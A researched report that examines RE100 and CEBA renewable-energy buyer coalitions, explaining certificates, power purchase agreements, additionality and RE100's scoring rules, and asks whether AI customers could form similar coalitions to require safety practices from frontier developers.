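# RE100 and Corporate Renewable-Energy Buyer Coalitions as a Model for Collective AI Purchasing

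## What renewable-energy buyer coalitions are and why AI buyers might copy them

A buyer coalition is a group of purchasers that publicly commit to the same buying rule, buy together, or lobby together as customers. The best-known one in electricity is RE100, whose more than 400 member companies have each pledged to use only renewable power. A related group in the United States, the Corporate Energy Buyers Association (CEBA), helps companies contract for clean electricity and lobbies on their behalf. Both go back to 2014. A newer idea is that companies that buy artificial intelligence could agree to buy only from developers that meet certain safety conditions. How encouraging the energy coalitions' record is for this idea depends on whether their pledges led to additional wind and solar plants or mainly changed which companies could claim the output of plants that would have been built anyway,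 which is disputed.

Companies form renewable-energy buyer coalitions partly because even the largest of them buy a small share of the electricity sold. Google's worldwide electricity use had reached 10 terawatt-hours (TWh) by 2018, according to Kobus, Nasrallah and Guidera (2021), in *The Role of Corporate Renewable Power Purchase Agreements*. A terawatt-hour is a million megawatt-hours (MWh), and one megawatt-hour runs an average American home for about five weeks. American shops, offices and factories together used about 2,307 TWh in 2019. Google, one of the world's largest corporate buyers, used less than half a percent of that amount, and most companies are far smaller. An ordinary customer that asks its utility for wind power therefore has very little bargaining power. If it pays extra, it bears the whole cost, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower emissions.

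Acting together should help with both difficulties. Climate Group's *About us* estimates that commercial and industrial companies use around half of the world's electricity, so suppliers and governments have reason to notice a large enough group of them. Companies are also more willing to pay for cleaner power if their rivals have promised to do the same.

A handful of buyers, though, are big enough to matter on their own in the market for new wind and solar contracts, as opposed to the electricity market as a whole. Kobus and colleagues cite figures in which seven companies, among them Google, Facebook, Walmart and Amazon, made over 60 percent of the corporate renewable purchases that CEBA's predecessor tracked in 2019. The pattern has lasted. Clancy (2026) reports in *Clean energy trade group CEBA names new chair* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have dominated the American deals.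 This concentration makes it hard to tell how much a coalition adds to what its largest members would have done anyway.

### Why a buyer needs certificates

A company connected to a public grid cannot choose which power plants supply its electricity. Wind farms, gas plants and nuclear reactors all feed the same network, and every customer draws on the mix being generated at that moment. Two neighbours on one street get identical electricity even if one of them pays for a "green" tariff. Except in cases such as solar panels on its own roof, a company that says "we run on renewable power" is therefore claiming the right to count particular generation as its own, rather than describing the electricity it receives.

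Energy attribute certificates record that right. Each one is a tradable record that a stated source generated one megawatt-hour (MWh) of electricity. They are called renewable energy certificates (RECs) in North America and guarantees of origin in Europe. A wind farm that generates 10,000 MWh receives 10,000 certificates. A company that obtains these certificates and retires them, which means permanently removing them from circulation, can claim to have used that wind power. Retirement stops other companies from claiming the same power.

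The rest of the vocabulary is easiest to follow through one invented customer, a bottling plant that uses 10,000 MWh a year.

The bottler's simplest option is to keep paying its local utility and buy 10,000 certificates from a wind farm several states away. These certificates are called unbundled because the bottler buys them separately from the electricity they describe. Kobus and colleagues note that advocates of faster renewable growth rate this method as the least effective, largely because existing wind farms keep earning certificates every year, so buying them does not by itself ensure that anyone builds a new wind farm.

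A larger step is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a contract, usually for 10 to 20 years, to buy a generator's output at an agreed price. Our bottler might promise a developer $40 per megawatt-hour for 15 years from a wind farm that hasn't been built yet. In a physical PPA, the developer supplies the electricity itself. In a virtual PPA, the two only settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price in cash. If the wind farm sells its power on the market for $30 per megawatt-hour, the bottler pays the developer $10 for each one. If the market price is $50, the developer pays the bottler $10. Either way the developer ends up with $40, while the bottler typically receives the certificates and still gets its electricity from the local utility. Virtual PPAs made up the vast majority of contracts between American companies and renewable projects when Kobus and colleagues wrote.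 A steady price can be worth a lot to a developer because of how banks lend.

Additionality means that a purchase causes something, such as new generation, that would not have happened otherwise. The bottler's contract was additional if the bank would have refused to finance the wind farm without it. Buying certificates from a wind farm that has stood since 2012 and would have kept running anyway is not additional. Kobus and colleagues count PPAs as additional because they enable capacity that "otherwise might not have been constructed". "Might not" is weaker than "would not", and most of the argument about corporate purchasing is over that difference, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the company had not signed.

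Regulatory surplus is the part of an activity that goes beyond what the law requires. Many American states require utilities to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. If the state's minimum is 30 percent, and 30 percent of the bottler's supply is renewable for that reason, the bottler has added nothing beyond the legal requirement. Any extra certificates it buys are surplus, provided no utility counts them towards its quota. The certificates from the 2012 wind farm may meet this definition without leading to any new renewable generation.

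Scope 2 emissions are those a company reports for the electricity, heat, steam and cooling it buys, and there are two ways to calculate them. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid. If that grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, the bottler reports 4,000 tonnes. The market-based method uses the contracts and certificates the company holds, so with 10,000 wind certificates the bottler reports zero. The bottler's operations and the power stations supplying it are the same in both calculations. Much of the dispute over renewable pledges is about how far that 4,000-tonne difference corresponds to a change at any power station.

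Corporate targets mostly follow the logic of the second method and use annual matching, which compares a company's renewable purchases with its electricity consumption over a whole year. In an example from Kobus and colleagues, a company that consumes 500,000 MWh and contracts for 250,000 MWh of renewable generation reports that it is 50 percent renewable, whether or not that generation occurred when the company needed the power.

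### RE100 and CEBA

Climate Group, a non-profit that campaigns on climate change with businesses and governments, launched RE100 at Climate Week in New York in 2014. It runs the initiative with CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental disclosures, including RE100 members' progress reports, according to RE100's website. Each member promises to use 100 percent renewable electricity across its whole business by a stated year, under rules about what counts toward that target. Climate Group's stated aim extends beyond members' own consumption to zero-carbon grids, and it treats their promises as a signal of demand to governments and markets.

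RE100's members use more than 550 TWh of electricity a year across more than 150 markets, which is more than South Korea uses, according to Climate Group's *RE100*. A company must ordinarily use at least 100,000 MWh a year to join, and companies whose main business is generating power are not eligible. The basic fee is $6,750 a year, which is small compared with the power bill of a company that size.

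RE100's membership has stopped growing, at least for now. Yearly counts in *RE100について*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, rose from 14 members in March 2015 to 223 in March 2020 and 399 in March 2023. Membership then grew by 29 in one year and 16 in the next, reaching 444 in March 2025, but was 443 in March 2026. Over those last twelve months, Japanese membership rose from 91 to 95, while membership elsewhere fell from 353 to 348. Climate Group's *RE100 Members* lists more than a dozen companies as having joined in 2025, which suggests that a fair number of others left. One possible reason for the standstill is that RE100 tightened its entry terms in March 2025, moving the latest target year for most new members from 2050 to 2040. One flat year is weak evidence of decline, but it means that RE100 can no longer be assumed to gain influence through rising membership.

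CEBA began in 2014, when the World Resources Institute (WRI), the Rocky Mountain Institute, WWF and Business for Social Responsibility formed the Renewable Energy Buyers Alliance (REBA) to help companies overcome obstacles to buying renewable power. REBA later became an independent membership organisation, starting with over 300 companies, according to WRI's *U.S. Companies Charge Forward on Renewables with Launch of New REBA Organization*. Clancy dates its independence to 2019 and reports two later name changes. "Renewable" became "Clean" in 2021 to include other low-carbon sources, and "Clean" quietly became "Corporate" in March 2026. The outgoing chair, Michael Terrell of Google, said that commitments "haven't wavered".

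Clancy puts CEBA's membership at more than 300, while CEBA gives a figure of over 420 companies. The list CEBA displays includes energy companies such as Constellation, Shell and ExxonMobil as well as customers such as Walmart and Disney. CEBA's stated goal is for the American electricity system to be 90 percent carbon-free by 2030. A member can share that goal for the national grid without promising anything about its own purchases, as RE100 members must.

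So "coalition" covers at least three activities, and evidence about one of them says little about the others.

The first is pledging, in which each company makes the same public promise and keeps it by its own means. Members keep the promise mostly to protect their reputations, and developers can see from the combined promises that customers will be there. RE100 is a pledge of this kind. It buys no electricity, and a member may choose among several accepted methods, from owning solar panels to buying certificates. The weakness is that a company under pressure to save money will look for the cheapest accepted method.

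Companies can go further by pooling their demand in a joint purchase. Kobus and colleagues point out that developers need customers with large loads and good credit, which shuts out many smaller firms. Five bottlers that sign alongside one big retailer may interest a wind farm developer, even if each bottler alone would not. *Plenary Speakers*, a page for a CEBA conference, lists a session on such aggregated PPAs. Companies can also take a halfway approach, buying separately but giving suppliers the same requirements.

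Lobbying matters most where there is nothing suitable to buy. In some countries the rules leave even a determined company few ways to contract for renewable power, or none at a tolerable price. Climate Group says it uses its members' combined weight to press for policy change, and its *Unlocking corporate leadership on renewables* (2026) is mostly about that work. In the United States, CEBA signed two letters to Congress in September 2025 urging faster permits. A coalition whose members' purchases cause little new generation could still do a great deal of good by getting a bad rule repealed.

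### The equivalent for AI

An AI buyer coalition along these lines would consist of companies that agree to buy AI services only from developers that meet stated safety conditions. Members might insist, for instance, that an outside body test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, and that the developer publish the results. The most important sellers are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable models. The buyers could be banks, hospitals, law firms, retailers, or software companies that build products on someone else's model.

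AI buyers might copy these coalitions because they face a similar problem to electricity buyers. A bank can negotiate private terms for how an AI developer handles its data, but how the developer tests its models, protects them from theft, or decides to halt a training run is the same for all customers, much as everyone on a grid shares the same mix of power stations. A large developer loses little revenue when one customer leaves, and if one customer does win an improvement, its competitors benefit without having negotiated for it.

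The comparison between electricity buyers and AI buyers has limits. An AI customer normally knows whose model it is paying for, so it needs no certificate to trace the product to its maker. But it cannot see inside the developer, where the conduct in question takes place. An electricity buyer can also meet its pledge through a distant wind farm without changing how its own utility operates, whereas an AI buyer's safety condition would apply directly to its supplier. These points follow from how the two products are sold, and there is no experience with an actual AI coalition to check them against.

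Some of the most experienced coalition buyers would also be sellers in an AI market. Google and Microsoft have belonged to RE100 since 2015, and both sell AI. CEBA's board includes both companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. Many other RE100 members, such as Barclays, Novartis and Walmart, would more naturally be customers.

Additionality therefore matters for AI buyers too, but it applies to safety practices instead of power plants. Buyers would need to know which of the three activities, if any, would lead a frontier developer to adopt a safety practice it would not have adopted anyway.

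No private coalition of this kind was publicly visible in early December 2026, though a quiet understanding among a few large customers would be harder to spot. The closest example is a group of public agencies. In 2023, San José, California, asked vendors about privacy and data use in their AI products and met with reluctance. Its staff found that other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November, according to City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. The resulting GovAI Coalition published standard contract clauses and a standard fact sheet for vendors to complete during procurement. Carnegie Endowment (2024) singled out these documents as the most important for changing how agencies buy AI. Andrews (2026), in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, reported that by April 2026 the coalition had members in over 900 agencies and a shared hub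 for contracts, and that San José's council had voted to turn it into an independent non-profit.

This is real coordination among AI customers, and it grew faster than RE100 did. But its main documents are templates that agencies may use, which is much weaker than a shared promise to turn a vendor away. The agencies came together over privacy and data handling, and those concerns are more about the particular product a city buys than about how a frontier developer trains and tests its next model.

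Most other joint efforts on AI safety come from the companies that sell AI. In 2024 Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI, in which technology companies set security standards for the tools they develop (Axios, *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards*, 2024). Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). In December several of the same firms signed ten principles for responsible development drafted in Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). These are developers' promises about their own conduct. A buyer coalition would add customers who had agreed in advance to buy elsewhere if a developer fell short.

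## How RE100 turns a pledge into a reported percentage

RE100 does its own calculation before accepting a company's claim that it runs on 100 percent renewable electricity. Every year it collects members' purchasing data, decides which purchases satisfy its rules, and publishes a percentage for each company. In the latest results, members claimed that 53 percent of their electricity was renewable, and RE100 recognised 42 percent.

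### From a promise to a line in a table

A company starts by choosing a target year, normally no later than 2040. Under RE100's joining criteria, companies with headquarters in Asia, Africa or South America can apply for a date as late as 2050. Most new members should also set interim targets of at least 70 percent by 2030 and 90 percent by 2035. The pledge covers subsidiaries in which the company owns half or more, and electricity the group generates for itself. Apart from small exemptions, a manufacturer can't leave out its South Korean factory on the grounds that renewable power is scarce there.

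After that, the member answers CDP's questionnaire every year. Under RE100's reporting guidance for 2026, the online form opened in mid-June and closed in late October. The member enters its total electricity consumption and splits it by country. It then adds a line for each renewable purchase, giving the megawatt-hours, purchase method, country of generation, certificate registry, year the plant opened and year the contract began.

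CDP checks each line against RE100's technical criteria, which set out what counts, and recognises the claims that pass. It adds the recognised purchases to the renewable power the company generated and used itself, then divides the sum by the company's total consumption. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), RE100 judges claims on what members disclose and does not prescribe which documents they must hold. It does require outside verification, but most companies' existing emissions audits satisfy this.

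The results appear the following year in a public progress table. As RE100 (2026) explains in *How RE100 members are held to account*, each entry shows the company's target year, recognised percentage and past results. A "claim quality" bar sorts the company's claims into eight groups, from those that meet every rule to those RE100 considers non-credible. Members that want RE100 to support a public statement about their progress must use the recognised percentage. The table has also shown each company's own figure, but RE100 is dropping that column, starting with the results for 2025 reporting.

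### Why 53 percent became 42

RE100 (2025) published its latest results in the *2024 Annual Disclosure Report* in May 2025. It had asked 424 companies to report, and 405 did, most commonly for calendar year 2023. Together they used 545 TWh of electricity, about 2 percent of the world's generation. They claimed 289 TWh of it as renewable, and RE100 recognised 231 TWh.

Missing country data seems to explain most of the 58 TWh difference between those two figures. Eight companies, which used 57 TWh, did not break down their consumption by country. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Starbucks and the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev used nearly all of that electricity. RE100 needs the breakdown because it assesses each market separately. If a company holds certificates for 5 TWh of European wind power but used only 3 TWh in Europe, the other 2 TWh of certificates don't count. RE100 cannot detect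 such an excess without country figures, so it recognises none of the claims of a company that omits them, even if the contracts behind those claims are good.

The near match between 57 and 58 is partly a coincidence, because the eight companies did not claim all their electricity as renewable. Anheuser-Busch InBev, for example, claimed only 74 percent. Some of the gap must come from other failings, such as certificates from the wrong market, purchases that exceeded a company's use, and claims with no supporting detail.

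Still, a few large companies have an outsized effect. Of the 141 companies that claimed at least 90 percent renewable electricity, RE100 recognised that level for 111, but those 111 used only 79 TWh of the group's 156 TWh. The biggest electricity users in the group mostly could not or did not support their claims.

Individual scores can change sharply from year to year as a result. Alphabet claimed 100 percent but received a recognised score of zero for the second year in a row, after scoring 55 percent the year before that. Anheuser-Busch InBev fell from 62 percent to zero in a single year, probably because it stopped supplying the country data rather than because it lost its renewable supply. RE100 warns that its ranking of the largest buyers through PPAs omits some very large known buyers for the same reason. Walmart leads that ranking with 3.5 TWh, and Google and Microsoft do not appear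 in it.

The 42 percent therefore reflects both how much renewable electricity members bought and how fully they documented it. With full disclosure, the share of members' electricity that met RE100's rules would probably have been between 42 and 53 percent. Alphabet and Microsoft were among the members that left out the most information. This could make the model harder to copy, because AI buyers would depend on those companies' disclosures.

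### What members buy

Unbundled certificates are the largest source of members' renewable electricity, at 39 percent of the volume reported in the May 2025 results. Contracts with electricity suppliers, such as a utility's green tariff, provide 29 percent, and PPAs provide 27 percent, split almost evenly between physical and virtual. The rest comes from companies' own generation and from renewable power that utilities deliver by default.

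The share supplied by PPAs has fallen from 35 percent two reports earlier. Their volume rose from 64 to 75 TWh, but that was only about 11 TWh of a total increase of more than 90 TWh. Over the same period, unbundled certificates rose from 73 to 108 TWh and supplier contracts from 36 to 79 TWh. RE100 attributes the decline in share to its growth in Asian markets where companies have little access to PPAs. Companies headquartered in Asia accounted for 94 percent of the electricity used by the newest members.

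The same thing happened among companies that had been members throughout, so new recruits don't fully explain it. RE100 followed 305 companies that reported in all three cycles from the 2022 report to the 2024 report. Their claimed share rose from 48 to 58 percent while their electricity use grew by over 12 percent. Unbundled certificates and supplier contracts accounted for most of the increase, and PPAs supplied hardly any more than before. Purchases in Asia may again explain some of this, because existing members were also buying more there. These companies' recognised share rose much less over the same two years, from 41 to 44 percent.

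This sample needs careful reading because at least 88 of its 305 companies went through a merger, acquisition or sale of a division, and RE100 does not adjust earlier years to match. If a brewer at 90 percent buys a rival of equal size at 10 percent, its score drops to 50 percent even if neither company cancels a contract. Disclosure problems also cut the recognised shares of Alphabet and Anheuser-Busch InBev from 55 and 38 percent to zero, although both reported in all three cycles. Their zeros lower the group's result, so the three-point rise probably understates what the other companies achieved.

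### Rules on age, place and fuel

RE100 has tightened its rules several times, usually to encourage members to make purchases that do more for new generation. The most important change is a limit on the age of power plants. Electricity from plants that neither opened nor had a major refit in the past 15 years can now count towards at most 15 percent of a company's total consumption.

The age limit has generous exemptions. It does not apply to a company's own generation, to power from panels on its site, or to an "original off-taker", meaning a customer whose contract began when the plant opened. A company that signed up with a new solar farm in 2006 can keep counting the farm's output, because it committed when the developer needed a buyer. The exemption for arrangements that began before 2024 is harder to justify. In a sample case in RE100's guidance, a company's one-off market purchases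 of certificates from a 1961 Norwegian dam are exempt because the company started buying them in 2023.

RE100 thinks the limit was already changing behaviour before it took effect. Plants less than 15 years old supplied 63 percent of members' purchases in the May 2025 results, up from 53 percent a year earlier. But members also gave opening dates for 73 percent of their supply, up from 52 percent, so some of the increase may come from plants whose dates were missing from the earlier report. The average age of the plants also rose over the same year, from 11 to 13 years, whereas a switch to newer plants should have lowered it.

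A company can also only count electricity generated in the same market where it used power, and RE100 changed the boundary of the European market in 2022. According to Greenfact (2022), a trade publication, the new boundary covers places in both the EU single market and the AIB, the association through which European countries exchange guarantees of origin. An older definition accepted any AIB member. RE100 (2022) allowed companies to keep using the older boundaries for contracts that started before 1 January 2024. Under the new boundary, Norwegian hydropower can cover a German factory but not an Irish one, since RE100's guidance treats Ireland as a separate market.

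Two more rules take effect with reporting in 2027. In markets where energy attribute certificates are common, RE100 will recognise power bought from the grid only if someone has retired a certificate for it. Until now, a contract alone was sometimes enough. RE100 will also stop recognising electricity from biomass that a power station burns together with coal. RE100's *Co-firing Q&As* (2025) argues that this practice prolongs the use of coal and draws money away from other renewables. RE100 considered applying the ban in 2025 but gave members two more years.

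It is still unknown how far the age limit will lower scores, because the May 2025 results predate it. In April 2025, RE100 (2025) said the next progress table would come out in the first quarter of 2026. But in June 2026, RE100's *Our publications* still listed the May 2025 report as the newest, and RE100 does not appear to have released a later one by early December.

### One company's figures

An invented example shows how much these rules can matter. A bottling group used 1,000,000 MWh in 2025: 500,000 in Germany, 300,000 in the United States, 100,000 in Ireland and 100,000 in South Korea. It signed its wind-farm PPA in 2021, when the farm opened, and bought all its certificates in 2025.

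| Where the group used power | What it bought | Claimed (MWh) | Recognised (MWh) | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Virtual PPA with a Spanish wind farm | 200,000 | 200,000 | New plant in the same market |
| Germany | Certificates from a 1961 Norwegian dam | 300,000 | 150,000 | Old plant, so the 15 percent allowance applies |
| Ireland | Certificates from the same dam | 100,000 | 0 | Outside the Irish market |
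| United States | Certificates from a Texas wind farm opened in 2015 | 320,000 | 300,000 | More certificates than consumption |
| South Korea | Nothing | 0 | 0 | |
| **Total** | | **920,000** | **650,000** | |

The group calculates 92 percent by adding up its purchases, but RE100 gives it 65 percent. Under the earlier rules, which had no age limit and a wider European market, the same purchases would have scored 90 percent. The score would therefore fall 25 points without any change at a power station. If the group forgot to split its consumption by country, it would score zero.

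In RE100's worked example, "Company A" claims slightly more renewable electricity than it uses in total, but its reported renewable share is only 64 percent. RE100 excludes 211,492 MWh of purchases from old plants that exceed the allowance, more than it excludes for all the company's other errors combined.

### What happens when a member falls short

RE100's published joining criteria contain no penalty for missing a target year. Under those criteria, RE100 will ask a company to withdraw if it no longer meets the membership requirements. Doubtful cases go to an advisory committee, and a company facing removal can argue its case.

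RE100 justifies its leniency by arguing in its FAQs that, where no renewable electricity is for sale, a missed target "is not a failure of the company" but of the market. Only 4 percent of members operating in South Korea buy enough renewable electricity to cover all their consumption there. RE100 does not let companies make up the shortfall with certificates from another market, because it wants the shortfall to stay visible to governments. This approach makes sense for a coalition that sees itself largely as a lobby, but it does not excuse companies that fall short where supply is plentiful.

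The members' records suggest that RE100 enforces its requirements lightly, even the duty to report. Capital One, an American bank with a target year of 2018, and Gürmen Group, a Turkish clothing company, both filed nothing for three consecutive cycles, but Climate Group still listed them as members in August 2026. ING, a Dutch bank that had promised 100 percent by 2020, also remained on the list after falling from a recognised 99 percent to 84 percent in the May 2025 results.

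Members can also change their target dates. Fifteen reported doing so in the May 2025 results, eight to an earlier year and seven to a later one. RE100's *Increasing Ambition* celebrates companies that chose earlier dates, including Sony and the chipmaker TSMC. Postponements get less publicity, but comparing the May 2025 table with the August 2026 list reveals some. DEKRA, a German testing company with a recognised share of 57 percent in the earlier table, moved its target from 2025 to 2030. Iron Mountain, a storage company, moved from 2040 to 2050 even though it had already reached 82 percent. The Indian technology company Infosys, by contrast, moved from 2035 to 2030.

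The average target year across all members, weighted by electricity use, has stayed at 2035, but for existing members it slipped from 2032 to 2034 in one year. RE100 says this is mainly because electricity use grew, especially at large companies with distant targets, rather than because companies postponed their targets.

Equinix, General Mills, Eli Lilly and the banks BBVA and DBS were all in the May 2025 table but had gone from the list by August 2026. RE100 does not seem to have announced expelling any of them, and the list does not show whether a company resigned or RE100 removed it. Poor performance is not an obvious common factor. Eli Lilly had a recognised share of just 27 percent, but Equinix was at 86 percent and General Mills, one of the ten largest PPA buyers in RE100's ranking, was at 95 percent. If companies like these are leaving because the rules have become stricter or the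 publicity less valuable, tougher penalties would make the problem worse, but the available evidence does not establish whether that is why they left.

### What the percentage measures

RE100's percentage is the share of a company's annual electricity use covered by its own generation and by purchases that pass tests of age, location and documentation. The figure is much more informative than a company's own announcement because it lets readers compare members and identify the weakest claims.

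But two companies with the same score may have had very different effects on supply. If the bottling group replaced its American certificates with a PPA that got a new wind farm built, its score would still be 65 percent. RE100 also doesn't require regulatory surplus, so renewable power that a government obliges a company to buy counts towards its target as long as the purchase meets the other rules. Timing is loose too, since RE100 suggests accepting certificates from a 21-month window around each reporting year.

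It is hard to tell from these figures whether members' purchases add to the renewable supply. In China, RE100 members' recognised share rose from 50 to 59 percent in one year, while the grid was about 30 percent renewable in 2022. Members may have helped to finance new plants, or they may have claimed a larger share of the output from plants China was building anyway, leaving less for other customers. China added 134 gigawatts of renewable capacity in the first half of 2024, which RE100 attributes to existing government policies. In Argentina, by contrast, members' contracts gave them a recognised share of 33 percent, roughly what an ordinary customer gets from a grid that was 34 percent renewable.

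RE100 asks members how their purchasing helps bring new capacity onto the grid, but it doesn't use the answers to calculate the percentage. It separates direct effects, such as financing a plant, from indirect ones, such as encouraging other developers to build. In the May 2025 results, 289 companies described how they try to buy with impact.

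## What buying unbundled certificates does to electricity supply

Unbundled certificates are the largest source of RE100 members' renewable electricity, so the value of the pledge depends heavily on whether buying them gets new plants built. An unbundled certificate probably adds far less renewable electricity than the megawatt-hour it stands for, and in Europe close to nothing. In theory, corporate demand raises the price of certificates, wind and solar farms earn more per megawatt-hour, and developers build some projects that would otherwise have lost money. But the payments have usually been small and unpredictable, and many have gone to plants that already existed.

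### How much a new buyer adds

Suppose a company that uses 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, or 100,000 MWh, which is RE100's usual minimum for joining, starts buying certificates for all of it. Its demand raises the certificate price slightly, so sellers offer more certificates and some other buyers decide not to buy them.

The split between these two responses depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which sellers increase the quantity they offer when the price rises by 1 percent. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which other buyers change their purchases. It is normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute size. If D is the number of certificates the new buyer wants at the original price, then:

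**Added quantity = D × supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity)**

The formula works because the price settles where the extra certificates sellers offer, plus those other buyers give up, equal D. With a supply elasticity of 1 and a demand elasticity of 0.5, sellers add two-thirds of the 100 GWh and other buyers give up the remaining third. If sellers can't offer any more certificates, the new buyer only displaces other buyers. If other buyers will pay any price, sellers add the full 100 GWh.

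One company's small size relative to the market makes no difference. Europeans used certificates for about 860 TWh in 2025, so with those elasticities our company would raise the price by less than a hundredth of a percent. But every seller and every other buyer faces that increase, and their small responses add up to 100 GWh.

However, the formula counts certificates, and an extra certificate does not necessarily mean extra electricity. For example, a Norwegian dam built in 1961 generates the same power whether or not anyone buys its certificates.

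Europe can also issue many more certificates without building new plants, according to a consultants' report for the European Commission, *Technical assistance to monitor functioning of the guarantees of origin (GO) system* (2025). Between 5 and 8 percent of European certificates expire unused in a typical year. Plant owners obtain certificates for over 90 percent of hydropower, but for only about half of wind power and a third of solar power. Some countries, including Germany, don't issue them for subsidised plants, and many owners of small solar installations don't bother with the paperwork.

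With so much in reserve, a small price rise can bring out many extra certificates. The supply elasticity is then high, so the formula gives an answer close to the full 100 GWh even if there is no new wind power. Converting certificates to electricity requires multiplying by the share of the extra certificates that comes from plants built because of the higher price. Nobody can observe that share directly, so researchers infer it from prices, investors' behaviour and models.

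### What certificates cost

Voluntary certificates in the United States stayed above $2 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Clean energy procurement held up in 2025 with more diversified approaches* (2026). European certificates were far cheaper, at about €0.20 at the end of that year, but recovered to more than €1 in early 2026. Serbia Energy's *Croatia sells over 313,000 guarantees of origin in renewable energy auctions* reports prices of €1.30 for Croatian wind and €1.45 for German wind generated early in 2026.

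The table shows what our company would pay at these prices, and how much the same certificates would earn for a new wind farm of about 35 megawatts that generates 100 GWh a year. For the American farm's income from power, the table uses $25.80 per megawatt-hour, an average contract price for 2014 to 2023 from *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment* (O'Shaughnessy, 2025). For Europe, it uses €55.05, the average for new solar contracts reported in PV Tech's *Solar PPA prices in Q1 2026 fall in Europe* (2026), as a rough stand-in for wind.

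| Market | Certificate price per MWh | Buyer's yearly bill | Farm's yearly income from power | Certificates' share of farm's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | $2.00 | $200,000 | $2.6 million | 7% |
| Europe, end of 2025 | €0.20 | €20,000 | €5.5 million | 0.4% |
| Europe, early 2026 | €1.00 | €100,000 | €5.5 million | 1.8% |

These shares are somewhat high. The American share leaves out tax credits, and including a subsidy of $21 per megawatt-hour, the level around 2010, would cut it to about 4 percent. The table also assumes that the farm receives the full price. In a rough survey for the European Commission study, market participants estimated that producers receive about 40 percent, with the rest going to fees, administration, and traders' allowance for uncertainty.

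Industrial customers in Europe pay around €150 per megawatt-hour for electricity, so our company's power bill is about €15 million. At European certificate prices, the company can go from zero to "100 percent renewable" by adding less than 1 percent to that bill.

Old hydropower is a major reason European certificate prices are this low. The owners of most dams paid off construction costs long ago and can profit from any certificate price that more than covers the fees. Most corporate buyers want certificates to report zero emissions. Certificates from any renewable source allow this, so wind and solar certificates sell for about the same price as hydropower ones.

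American prices are low for a different reason. State quotas require many utilities to buy certificates at almost any price, so utilities outbid voluntary buyers wherever those quotas are binding. Companies therefore buy mostly from places with no binding quota. More than half of the voluntary supply comes from Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, where wind farms are comparatively cheap to build, so voluntary buyers' money tends to go where developers probably need it least.

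### Whether certificates decide American wind projects

*Additionality of Wind Energy Investments in the U.S. Voluntary Green Power Market* (Gillenwater, Lu and Fischlein, 2014) tested whether certificate income could have made otherwise unviable wind farms financially viable. It covered 248 farms registered with Green-e, the largest American programme that certifies voluntary green power. The researchers estimated each farm's hourly output from weather data, then calculated the price per megawatt-hour it would need over 25 years to cover its costs and give investors an adequate return, after tax breaks. They compared this with the average wholesale price in the farm's state, first without certificate income and then with $2.10 per megawatt-hour added, or $6.70 in western states, where certificates were more expensive at the time.

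If investors could rely on those certificate prices for all 25 years, the extra income would make a small number of unprofitable farms profitable. But developers could rarely sell voluntary certificates on contracts longer than three years, and investors said they usually valued uncontracted certificates at zero. Counting only three years of income made the effect imperceptible. Gillenwater had reached a similar conclusion in *Probabilistic decision model of wind power investment* by simulating an investor's decision with figures from interviews with people in the American wind industry.

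In the 2014 model, some of the farms looked unprofitable even with certificates, yet developers had built them. Gillenwater and colleagues think the missing income probably came from utilities. Almost 96 percent of the sample could also sell certificates in states with an active quota market, where long contracts were available. If so, voluntary buyers would have been taking the certificates left over. This is plausible, but the researchers did not have the farms' accounts or know how many certificates each farm had sold to each buyer.

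O'Shaughnessy's study is the most serious attempt to show that voluntary demand matters. The US Environmental Protection Agency commissioned it for its Green Power Partnership, which encourages organisations to buy renewable power. O'Shaughnessy argues that looking at projects one by one misses the effect of extra money on an industry with thin margins. Voluntary certificates added 8 to 14 percent to the market revenue of the projects that sold them between 2014 and 2023, while the typical developer's annual return was only around 2 percent. The Center for Resource Solutions' *Impact of Voluntary Demand for Renewable Energy* also draws on O'Shaughnessy's interviews with developers and investors, which suggested that certificates are important to their decisions. The centre runs the Green-e certification programme, so it has a stake in the answer.

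O'Shaughnessy assumed that 1 percent more revenue brings 2 to 3 percent more renewable supply (a supply elasticity of 2 to 3). Under that assumption, voluntary certificates drove 17 to 43 percent of renewable deployment outside state quotas, or 7 to 18 percent of all deployment. Those figures include certificates sold as part of long-term power contracts. Certificates sold without such contracts are closer to what our company would buy, and by the same calculation each brings 0.13 to 0.40 MWh of generation. Even on this favorable estimate, a company that buys 100 GWh of certificates is responsible for 13 to 40 GWh of generation.

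The range is probably too high, partly because of an arithmetic error. If certificates raised supply by 40 percent above what it would otherwise have been, they account for 40 out of every 140 MWh, or less than 30 percent. Correcting for this lowers the range to about 0.12 to 0.28 MWh per certificate.

The elasticity is a bigger weakness. Brander, a professor of carbon accounting at Edinburgh, points out that it comes from a 2011 working paper on certificates that utilities must buy by law (Brander 2025). Developers can count on that demand for years ahead in a way they can't with voluntary buyers. By O'Shaughnessy's own figures, only about 15 percent of unbundled sales are made under contracts of more than a year. Queues for grid connections have also lengthened since 2011, so developers are less able to respond to a higher price.

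Brander also objects that the method assumes its conclusion, because it starts from the premise that "market inputs must result in market outputs". O'Shaughnessy acknowledges that a project counts as "driven" by a voluntary buyer even if another customer would have taken that buyer's place, so the figures do not measure additionality. They are a good reason to doubt that the American effect is exactly zero, but they are better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate.

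### Europe's surplus

The case that buying certificates increases renewable supply is weaker in Europe, where the market has about 100 TWh more certificates a year than buyers want. Since 2015, the volume issued has grown by an average of 74 TWh a year and the volume used by 59 TWh. In the European Commission study, consultants concluded from a survey and interviews that certificate income was "neither making nor breaking" the business case for new plants, and put it at less than 1 percent of what a project needs. Producers across Europe earned roughly €140 million from certificates at late-2024 prices, while Germany alone invested €37.3 billion in renewables in 2023.

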